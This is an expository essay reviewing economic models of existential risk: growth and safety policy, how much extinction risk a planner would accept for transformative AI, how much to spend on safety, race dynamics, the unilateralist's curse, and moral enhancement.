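The model unexpectedly implies that slowing technology down may not make society safer. Suppose first that the hazard depends only on the level of technology. A society that grows faster passes through the same dangerous levels but spends less time at each. Faster growth may raise the hazard over the next few years, but it can't raise the cumulative risk. If the society stops growing, the hazard stays constant and catastrophe becomes certain in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare this to sending the world back to 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repetitions they would presumably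 fail to survive them.

This conclusion is stronger with an optimal planner, because growth brings forward the time when people are willing to pay for safety. Faster expected growth also makes the future more valuable, which justifies more caution now. The effect can be small. In the example, jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. But very slow growth can make long-run survival impossible. If technology grew only as a power of time instead of exponentially, it would have to grow faster than *t*^5 to avoid this.

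These results assume that safety policy responds to technology. Suppose instead that policy improves on a fixed schedule, so that the hazard is *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows like (1 + *t*)^1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. The argument for faster growth therefore depends on governments tightening safety policy as technology advances. The authors say explicitly that they aren't arguing against regulating dangerous technologies, since in their model growth makes people safer by leading to strict regulation.

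### Risks from developing technology

Some dangers come from developing a technology rather than from having it. For example, an experiment might release a new virus, but if it doesn't, the danger is over once the experiment ends. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this "transition risk", and they call the danger of living with existing technology "state risk".

The economist Charles Jones studied transition risk in his 2016 "Russian roulette" model. *When Technology Goes Bad* explains that people in such a model can either stop, which is perfectly safe, or innovate, which increases their wealth by a constant proportion but carries a small chance of an invention that kills them.

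Suppose that each 1% improvement in technology carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula for this model implies that, if γ is 2, the planner stops improving technology when consumption reaches 101 times the level at which life is no better than death. If consumption starts at nine times that level, the chance of surviving until then is about 98%. If γ is 1.5, the planner stops at about 2,600 times that level, and the chance of survival is about 94%. If γ is below 1 and the risks are small, the planner never stops, and an invention eventually kills everyone.

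Optimal policy makes catastrophe avoidable in Jones's model when γ is 1 or more. A γ of exactly 1 is not enough in the model with state risk, because only Jones's planner can remove all the danger by stopping. Speed doesn't change the total risk before that point, because people run the same experiments at any speed. Jones's 2024 model of AI has the same feature.

In a richer version of Jones's model, inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that growth isn't bad in itself in this model, but it competes with safety for researchers and funding. This is a reason to redirect research, but it doesn't settle how fast research as a whole should go.

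Speed does matter if running experiments at the same time changes how dangerous they are. If doubling the pace more than doubles the hazard, faster development raises the total risk unless policy responds. An optimal planner may spend enough extra on safety that faster development lowers the total risk instead, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their model exaggerates this effect because it treats each safety measure as protecting against every experiment at once. That assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater to detect outbreaks, but not for safety equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself.

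The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) combines the two kinds of risk. The 2024 version is mostly about whether faster growth lowers total risk, while the new one is about which growth rate minimises it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that this rate is typically positive and may easily be high, and that a society growing more slowly than this faces no trade-off between consumption and safety. They now also emphasise technological solutions as much as the greater willingness to pay for safety that comes with wealth.

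Growth can still be too fast. According to a passage from the new version, reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, the safest growth rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest rate remains above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk.

Suppose, for example, that technology has to double before the world becomes safe. Existing technology carries a hazard of 0.1% a year. Developing new technology adds another 0.1% a year when growth is 2%, and this second hazard quadruples whenever the growth rate doubles. At 2% growth, the doubling takes about 35 years and the cumulative risk is about 6.9%. At 1% growth, it takes twice as long, and the longer exposure to existing technology raises the total to 8.7%. At 4% growth, it takes half as long, but the greater hazard from development also raises the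 total to 8.7%. If existing technology were perfectly safe, slower growth would always be safer.

### Is the present danger temporary?

The rising and falling hazard curve gives an economic reason to believe in a "time of perils", a period of high existential risk followed by lasting safety if humanity survives it. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we are living in one. His paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, which Harris (2023) condenses in *Summary*, also explains why it matters whether we are.

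Suppose that every century has the same value and that the risk of extinction is 20% in each. The expected value of the future is four centuries' worth. Halving the risk for this century alone raises it to 4.5. If the risk is 2% per century, the future is worth 49 centuries, and halving this century's risk raises that to 49.5. The gain is half a century in both cases. A higher risk gives us more to prevent, but it also means the people we save will probably have a shorter future. Even halving a 20% risk permanently would only raise the value of the future from four centuries to nine.

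So people who think the risk is high can't infer that reducing it is overwhelmingly important unless they also think the risk will later fall to a very low level. Thorstad requires it to fall below 1% per century within fifty centuries. He considers three arguments that this will happen: that humanity will grow wiser, that it will spread to other planets, and the Kuznets curve, which he regards as the best.

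His target was an earlier model that Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. In it, society divides its researchers between consumption and safety technology, and population growth drives progress. Under moderate assumptions, the hazard rate follows the same curve, rising and then falling. But it may never fall far enough if a larger economy is much more dangerous and research quickly becomes less productive.

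Thorstad objected that risk in this model comes from consumption, whereas the most worrying risks, such as bioterrorism, plausibly come from technology. He also thought it unclear whether more safety work would be enough. Technology for deflecting asteroids, for instance, might reduce the natural danger but could also be used to cause a collision. Even if the model correctly describes the best policy, governments may not follow it.

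Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply briefly that their new model is robust to his criticism. This is fair for the first objection, because the hazard now rises with technology even when the share that people consume stays the same. But the planner can still bring the hazard as close to zero as desired by giving up enough consumption. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a post about the 2020 model, defends this kind of assumption by arguing that ideas on paper do no direct damage, and that a civilisation could safely know how to make nuclear weapons if it never built any. The post calls this a speculative judgement. The argument is more convincing for nuclear weapons, which need large factories, than for a virus that a small group could make from published instructions.

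The second objection still applies to the new model, where the question is whether β is really greater than α. Readers of Harris suggested another way for the risk to fall. One of them, Wei Dai, found it hard to imagine a danger that would stay at 10% per century for ever. He argued that a civilisation that had discovered nearly every possible technology could build defences against all the known dangers without worrying about new ones. He put the chance that some danger has no affordable defence at perhaps 20%. Others thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might end the time of perils, and one complained that Thorstad had left this possibility to a footnote. A critic replied that it was wishful thinking to expect such an AI to remove almost all risk permanently.

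On the third objection, the authors accept that their result may weaken or even reverse if policy is bad enough. They cite Shulman and Thornley's view that present policy is far from optimal, even for governments that discount the future in the usual way. Policy doesn't have to be optimal from the start, since a period of neglect adds only a finite amount of risk. But governments must eventually start balancing consumption against safety, and continue for as long as technology keeps adding to the danger.

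## Models of how much extinction risk a rational planner accepts

The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model knowingly accepts a 35% chance that civilisation won't survive for ever, a risk that builds up over centuries. Other economists have asked how much risk a planner would accept at once, or within a few decades, for one very valuable technology.

Charles Jones, who devised the Russian roulette model, addressed this in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal in 2024. He imagined an artificial intelligence that raises economic growth to 10% a year, about five times the American average of the past 150 years, but might kill everyone.

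### When the planner stops

If society uses the AI for *T* years, its chance of surviving is e^(−δ*T*), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction. If it survives, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(*gT*), where *g*, the yearly growth rate, is 10%. Jones simplifies by assuming that all the growth and risk occur at once, and that survivors then consume a constant amount, *c*, for ever. Death again has a utility of zero.

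Now consider one more year of use. It adds *g* × *c* to consumption, and each extra unit is worth *u*′(*c*), the marginal utility of consumption, so the gain is about *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*). The cost is a probability δ of losing *u*(*c*), the whole utility of being alive. The planner stops when the two are equal, which means when

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/δ

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate drop out because they multiply the gain and the loss equally. Caring about future people therefore doesn't make this planner more careful, and Goetz had argued the same about gains that everyone shares.

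American agencies value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the $40,000 an average American consumed. If δ is 1%, *g*/δ is 10, so the planner keeps going until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. How long that takes depends on the curvature, γ. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the value of a year of life is 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown, so it reaches 10 only when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. With γ at 2, the value is 7 times the growth factor, minus 1, so it reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%.

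| γ | Years of use if δ = 1% | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction | Years of use if δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

When δ is 2%, *g*/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner stops at once in all three cases. The decision changes at a δ of about 1.67%. Jones says he made up both values of δ, and nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell them apart.

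With logarithmic utility, a safer technology can lead to more danger overall. If δ were 0.1%, then under Jones's rule the planner would use the AI for 940 years and accept a 61% chance of extinction. The example shows how much risk the planner will accept when utility has no upper bound, although ten centuries of 10% growth is not economically realistic. With the same δ and γ at 2, the planner would stop after 27 years and accept a less than 3% chance of extinction.

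People with different incomes would also disagree. If γ is 2 and δ is 2%, the average American would refuse to use the AI at all. Someone with half the average consumption would want to use it for more than five years, accepting a 10% risk of extinction, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Both are maximising expected utility, but only one decision can be made about a risk that everyone shares.

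### Unlimited growth and longer lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk of extinction, which the planner takes by adopting the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. If the planner adopts it and humanity survives, growth rises to 10% or, in the extreme case, consumption becomes infinite immediately. The AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that the planner would accept.

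| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. When γ is 2, an average American already has six-sevenths of the highest possible utility. If consumption would otherwise stay constant, the planner would accept a one-in-seven risk of extinction in return for infinite consumption. Ordinary growth would provide half of that benefit anyway, so the highest acceptable risk is one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

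This ceiling doesn't apply to the gains from longer lives. The planner discounts the future at 1% a year for impatience, net of births, and another 1% for deaths. Halving the death rate lowers the total from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of future utility worth a third more. A gain of a third justifies up to a 25% chance of losing everything, since 0.75 × 4/3 = 1. When γ is 2 or 3, this effect accounts for most of the accepted risk in the last two columns.

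Greater patience can raise or lower the extinction risk a planner accepts. When Jones lowers the discount rate enough to give the distant future much more weight, the planner with γ at 3 accepts a risk of less than 1% for infinite consumption alone, but 91% if the AI also halves the death rate. The second figure is so high partly because fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. But even with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time, and a planner who adds up all utility without discounting would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve that.

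These large figures depend on treating extinction only as a large number of deaths. Jones acknowledges that his planner regards the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everybody dies, and that many people think the second is worse. The planner also has to take the gamble now or never, though Jones notes that it might be better to wait until safety research has reduced the danger. If waiting delayed progress by a few years and halved the risk, a planner who would accept a 25% risk rather than give up the technology might still choose to wait.

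### A planner who refuses almost every risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Growiec and Prettner reached much stricter limits. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or something similar. They imagine an AI that does all economically valuable work better than people and takes over the most important decisions. The economy grows at 1.75% a year without this AI and at between 5% and 40% a year with it.

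The AI can end humanity in several ways. Its goals may be wrong from the start, in which case everyone dies immediately. Its goals may be right at first but impossible to correct later, in which case extinction comes after a delay. The danger may also grow with the economy. The table gives the limits on the risk the planner accepts when the discount rate is 3% and the AI raises growth to 30%. In the last column, the hazard rises with consumption toward a maximum.

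| γ | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Highest acceptable maximum hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 years | anything short of certainty | 8.9% a year |
| 1 | 42 years | 45% | 1.7% a year |
| 1.5 | 196 years | 0.28% | 0.009% a year |
| 2 | 379 years | 0.001% | 0.00004% a year |

A planner with γ at 1.5 won't accept a 0.3% chance of immediate extinction but would accept certain extinction in two centuries, because discounting makes the two losses about the same. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything that happens after year 196 has only about 0.28% of the weight of the whole future.

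Under some conditions the planner refuses the technology altogether. If the hazard rises without limit with the logarithm of consumption, a planner with γ at 1.5 or 2 refuses unless the link between hazard and consumption is too weak to show up in Growiec and Prettner's calculations. With γ at 2, a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction is enough for refusal at every growth rate and discount rate they tried. A planner who doesn't discount the future would not accept certain extinction at any date, because an endless future is worth infinitely more than one that ends.

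But these limits depend heavily on an assumption about how good life already is. The figures in the table imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the amount at which living is no better than being dead, which would put that amount at roughly a dollar a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the ratio at nine. With γ at 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's ratio makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. That would be $17 million for Jones's average American, compared with the $250,000 Jones derives from government practice.

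If we value a year of life at six years' consumption, as Jones does, and leave the rest of their model unchanged, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction rises from 0.28% to about 16% when γ is 1.5, and from 0.001% to about 8% when γ is 2. So bounded utility makes the planner more cautious in both papers, but the planner refuses almost every risk only if people are also already so well off that they have almost nothing to gain.

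### How much to spend on safety

A planner who accepts some risk may still give up a great deal to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner asked how much consumption their planner would give up every year, for ever, to make the AI completely safe. They used logarithmic utility; higher values of γ would give larger answers. In their central case, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. At 30% annual growth, this would set people back by only about seven years, though they would be poorer than today until then. The planner would give up about 25% to avoid a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk fifty years later.

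Jones (2025) starts from the value people put on their own lives in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* Someone who values their life at $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, although he doubts that this was the optimal amount.

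His model also accounts for how much spending reduces the risk. In the main case, AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 1% at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, leaving 0.75%. With γ at 2, people who care nothing for future generations should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If they also care about one future generation as large as their own, they should spend 29.5% a year.

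Jones then drew the uncertain inputs at random ten million times. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the published chapter, he concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP can be justified in most of the cases he considered. He told Stanford GSB (2026), his university's business school, that he can't give an exact figure, but "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". In slides from August 2025, he also raises the possibility of concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research. That might achieve some of the increase in lifespan that justified such large gambles in his earlier model, with less danger.

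The weakest input is how well safety spending works. Nobody has measured this, and in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise without knowing it. In Gan's scenario, developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The regulator wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below roughly 1% a month without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. This is impossible if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. If it is productive enough, a developer can do only safety research at first and then follow its original development schedule, reaching every stage the same number of months late. Because its computing power grows during the delay, the schedule then uses a smaller share of it and leaves more for safety.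 Under one version of this policy, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI over five years.

Gan reports the danger and the cost separately and doesn't judge whether the remaining 8% is acceptable. One way to judge the monthly limit is to apply Jones's stopping rule. A hazard of 1% a month is about 12% a year, so if a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the planner would accept that hazard only for growth above 72% a year.

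### When knowing about the risk weakens the case for prevention

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who learn of a higher extinction risk may become less willing to prevent extinction, because a benefit next year is worth less to someone who may not be alive to enjoy it. If the annual chance of extinction is *M* and a person's own annual chance of dying is *m*, a selfish person multiplies next year's utility by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*).

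For someone who cares equally about all their descendants, births can make up for deaths, so if the population is constant, *m* drops out and the multiplier is just 1 − *M*. Extinction risk always remains a reason to discount, because no one is born after extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging a higher risk makes people more impatient, which makes all long-term investments less attractive, including investments in survival.

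Whether this follows depends on which risk has gone up. Suppose every year of civilisation is equally valuable and people discount the future only for the risk of extinction. The expected length of the future is then one divided by the total hazard. Suppose also that policy can permanently remove part of this hazard but cannot reduce the rest, which is the background risk.

| Background hazard per year | Removable hazard per year | Years gained by removing it | Years gained by halving it |
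|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 500 | 167 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 750 | 150 |
| 0.3% | 0.1% | 83 | 36 |

A higher background risk greatly weakens the case for prevention. When it triples, removing the other hazard gains only 83 years instead of 500, because something else will probably end civilisation soon anyway. A higher removable risk strengthens the case if people can get rid of it completely. If they can only halve it, the gain falls slightly, because the remaining half acts like a background risk. Similarly, in Thorstad's example, cutting the risk for one century left it in place for all the others.

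Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk. This exception is broad, since people don't pay for safety measures they expect to fail. Jones's spending model is one example. As the one-time risk from AI rises from 0.5% to 1% and then 2%, the best level of spending rises from 8.3% of GDP to 15.8% and then 23.2%. In his model, other dangers only make people discount the future more, and he expects them to make little difference if they are small.

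The paradox is probably weak for ordinary people. If someone discounts at 3% a year for other reasons, tripling the background hazard from 0.1% to 0.3% makes the future worth only about 6% less. Growiec and Prettner cite experiments in which adults discounted at about 33% a year on average, far more than any plausible extinction risk could explain. The paradox matters most for people who hardly discount the future and so have the strongest reason to care about extinction.

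### Whose preferences count

In Jones's model, a planner with γ at 1 accepts a 33% chance of extinction and a planner with γ at 2 accepts 4%, though both have the same information and make no mistakes. Making them more rational would not narrow this gap, because they value extra consumption differently.

Growiec and Prettner warn that the everyday choices from which economists estimate γ may reveal little about how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Jones partly reasons in the other direction, from acceptable risk to γ. He finds it unappealing that a planner with γ at 1 or less would accept almost certain extinction for a chance of infinite consumption, and says that this fits economists' usual preference for higher values of γ. Rejecting a utility function because of what it recommends is a sensible way to work out one's values, but a model chosen to fit a judgement about acceptable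 risk can't then be cited as independent support for that judgement.

The calculations also don't predict what anyone will do. *Hedging the Singularity (2026)* considers a household that can block AI development by permanently giving up some of its consumption. If the household is risk-averse enough, it blocks development even when the owners of AI would gain more than everyone else lost, because it can't insure against being one of the losers. Growiec and Prettner instead expect a bias toward developing AI. They think the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, who may be unusually willing to gamble or may feel that their rivals leave them no choice.

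## When each party is rational and the group is not safe

The planners in these economic models count every gain and loss because they decide for everybody. A real government or company that does something dangerous usually keeps most of the benefit and bears only part of the risk. Economists call the risk that falls on others an externality. Externalities can lead a group to take risks that every member would rather avoid, even if none of them makes a mistake.

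### Ten states and a small risk

Suppose ten states can each run a research programme that is worth 1 to the state running it but has a 0.05% chance of destroying all ten. Each state values its own survival at 1,000. A state that goes ahead gains 1 and expects to lose 0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.5, so the programme is worthwhile for that state. Each of the other nine states also expects to lose 0.5, but the state running the programme ignores their losses. If all ten go ahead, the chance of destruction is about 0.5%. Each state then gains 1 and expects to lose about 5, which leaves it about 4 worse off than if none had gone ahead.

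This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both spend longer in prison if they both confess than if they both keep quiet. Likewise, each of the ten states does better by going ahead, whether or not the others do. Understanding the problem doesn't remove it, because a state that foresees the whole result still gains 0.5 by adding to the danger.

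For a gain of 1, each state will accept any risk below 0.1%, but the ten states together lose whenever the risk is above 0.01%. With a hundred states, the group's limit drops to 0.001%, while each state's own limit stays at 0.1%. Greater wealth would help, as it did in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If each state valued its survival at 10,000, none of them would run the programme. But at any level of wealth, each of the ten would still accept risks up to ten times the group's limit.

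Safety measures have the opposite problem. Suppose a defence costs 1 and removes a 0.05% risk of destroying all ten states. It is worth 5 to the group but only 0.5 to the state that pays for it, so no state will buy it alone. The economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh makes a related point in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture on the Australian Treasury's website. He expects economies to produce too much dangerous technology, because it brings profits or strategic advantage to whoever develops it, and too little defensive technology, because much of the benefit goes to rivals and future generations.

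### Races that reward carelessness

In the ten-state example, a state that goes ahead harms the others only by making them less safe. In a race to build a powerful technology, carelessness can also help one side beat another. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) for teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability between 0 and a limit, µ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI fails, there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e* measures enmity, so when *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

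Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case has *n* teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and each extra chance of winning is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is the size of the cut divided by *n*, because the team's own carelessness matters only if it wins. The gain and the cost are equal when

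*s* = µ/(*e* × *n*)

or the teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters.

If teams know their own capability but not their rivals', the weak ones take the most risk, since they have little chance of winning otherwise. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the risk depends on the gap between the two best teams. The leader chooses the highest safety level at which the runner-up would gain nothing by undercutting it. This level equals the gap divided by the enmity, *e*. If the gap is 0.3 and *e* is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

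The table applies their formulas to a few cases. When µ is 2, the range of capabilities is twice the largest advantage a team could gain by giving up all safety.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
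| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowing more usually makes the race more dangerous, but when enmity and µ are both low, the race can be safer if teams know about their rivals than if they know only about themselves. Extra teams also reduce the risk in one case. When teams know only their own capability, µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks.

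In all these equilibria, the most capable team wins, as it would if everyone chose full safety, so the large risks the teams take don't change who wins. They keep taking them because any team that became more careful on its own might lose to a careless rival. Even friendly teams may be in danger for this reason. With two teams that know only their own capability, µ at 2 and enmity at 0.1, the formula still gives a 10% risk. A weak team that expects an even weaker rival to be reckless would rather win the race itself than let that rival win.

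These percentages aren't estimates of any real danger. The model also fits extinction less well than other disasters, because if the disaster were extinction, an enmity of 1 would mean a team thought a rival's success was as bad as the end of humanity. Few people would say this after careful thought, though governments in a bitter conflict might behave as if they believed it.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the result of the race less certain. A higher score improves a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it, and a number called decisiveness sets how much a lead helps. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 73% if it is 10 and 99% if it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting safety is more likely to win a state the race. Emery-Xu, Park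 and Trager expect decisiveness to be low in early research, where luck matters a lot, and high when the last steps are clear.

This changes the earlier conclusion about information. States that learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety sharply if they find they are close. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. So openness about capabilities is a serious danger mainly in races where a small lead nearly settles the result.

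Emery-Xu and his co-authors also consider races in which the loser's experiments can cause the disaster too. Each state then has less control over the total risk and less reason to be careful. If the loser contributes half the risk and enmity is 0.9, safety can fall by 45% when no state knows its own capability or its rivals'. A careful state also becomes less careful when its rival is careless, because it has to keep up.

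Their historical evidence includes the American and Soviet race to build long-range missiles. Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress in the 1950s, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000. This fits the prediction that a state that thinks it is behind will compete harder, but the case is one of four chosen to illustrate four predictions, so it isn't much of a test. It also shows how quickly the United States built weapons but gives little evidence of how much safety it gave up to build them.

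### When well-meaning people disagree

In the examples so far, the parties care about different things, but a group can also make a dangerous choice when all its members want what is best for everyone. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a step that would affect several people and that any one of them could take. Each person estimates its value and takes the step if the estimate is above zero. Some will estimate too high and others too low, but the step happens if even one estimate is above zero.

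Suppose the step would be harmful, and each of ten people has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it would do good. The chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 and thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits, but it took only one, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

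The curse also applies when any one party can block a good action. If ten people must all agree to a useful safety measure, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly opposing it, there is a 40% chance that someone will block it. A treaty that every signatory must ratify has this weakness.

One proposed remedy is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This doesn't always produce agreement, and sharing may itself cause the harm if the information is dangerous. Another is for people to correct their own estimates. Someone considering acting alone should remember that their choice makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against acting, which is evidence that they are being too optimistic. In one version of the model, the typical error is as large as the typical difference in value between possible steps. In a group of two, each person should then act only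 if their estimate of the step's value is above 0.54 times the typical error. In a group of four, their estimate should be above the typical error itself.

The last remedy is to let the group decide. People can follow existing laws and institutions, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In the example with ten people, letting one person decide for everyone would cut the chance of a mistake from 40% to 5%, and requiring a majority would cut it to about three in a million. But these reductions depend on their errors being independent. If all ten relied on the same faulty study, a vote wouldn't help.

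American microbiologists used this remedy in 1974, when they agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. They kept to the pause until the following February, when a conference at Asilomar in California produced guidelines for resuming the research.

The obvious objection is that conformity would have prevented many good things. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and his co-authors, who mention this case, accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too conformist for other reasons. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, treats the possibility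 that unilateral action has done more good than harm as a serious weakness in their case.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) points out that existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should usually pass it on even if others have doubts, because later trials will look for side effects. He thinks the curse matters mainly where dangers are rare but extreme, regulation is weak or technologies are new. This seems right, and it limits what we can learn from historical cases such as Ellsberg's leak. Even if the leak had been a mistake, the country could have recovered from it, which would be impossible after a mistake that caused extinction.

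### More ability without more concern

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that making people more intelligent could increase the danger unless it also made them morally better. They first published the argument in 2008 and defended it in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011). Science is giving more and more people the power to cause enormous harm, and in a large population a few of them will want to use it. Drugs or genetic changes that improved people's thinking would speed up science and give that power to even more people. Persson and Savulescu therefore want research into biological ways of making people more altruistic and just.

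The risk of a catastrophe depends heavily on how many people could cause one. If each person who could release a deadly virus has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, a thousand such people create a yearly risk of about 0.1%. A million people raise it to about 63%. To bring the risk back down to 0.1%, each person would have to be a thousand times less likely to release the virus.

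Persson and Savulescu also think it is easier to cause great harm than to do equally great good. Any driver could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but few get the chance to save as many. The bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, answered with the example of a passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people. Persson and Savulescu replied that such opportunities are very rare. Their claim is more convincing when applied to extinction, since a single act could end all human life but none could keep it safe forever.

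The bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton replied in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010) that slowing science might be dangerous too. Smarter scientists might solve climate change or other threats that people can't handle now. Any biological method of moral improvement would also need much research, which better thinking would speed up. John Harris adds that better reasoning can improve people morally, since prejudice often involves false beliefs. The reply *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* similarly argues that improving someone's thinking partly means aiming at moral goods.

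Persson and Savulescu answered that they had only called scientific progress worse in one respect, and that they want both kinds of improvement. They speculate that technology has been harmful overall ever since it made the destruction of life on Earth possible, and will stay so until people can handle it responsibly. But they think science must continue, because people can't give up the destructive power they already have. Their argument gives a good reason not to rely on intelligence alone, but it doesn't show that more intelligence would increase the total risk, because intelligence could also improve defences.

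The ten-state example supports Persson and Savulescu's view that moral concern matters. If each state gave every other state's survival just over a ninth of the weight it gives its own, none would run the programme. But moral concern wouldn't prevent accidents or the unilateralist's curse, and Persson and Savulescu agree that negligence and incompetence are dangerous too.

### Repeated dealings, treaties and thresholds

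States can avoid the ten-state disaster without becoming kinder, because the example leaves out most of the ways they influence one another. Suppose the choice comes up every year. Each state refrains as long as all the others do, but if any state runs the programme, they all run it every year from then on. A state that runs it first gains 0.5 that year and loses about 4 in every later year. It will therefore refrain as long as it gives each year at least about 11% of the weight it gives the year before.

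Carrying out that threat would endanger the states that made it as well as the offender, so they might not do it. A penalty that falls only on the offender, such as a loss of trade, is more credible. It deters violations if the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught is more than 0.5. If the penalty is worth 2, inspectors need to catch only just over a quarter of violations.

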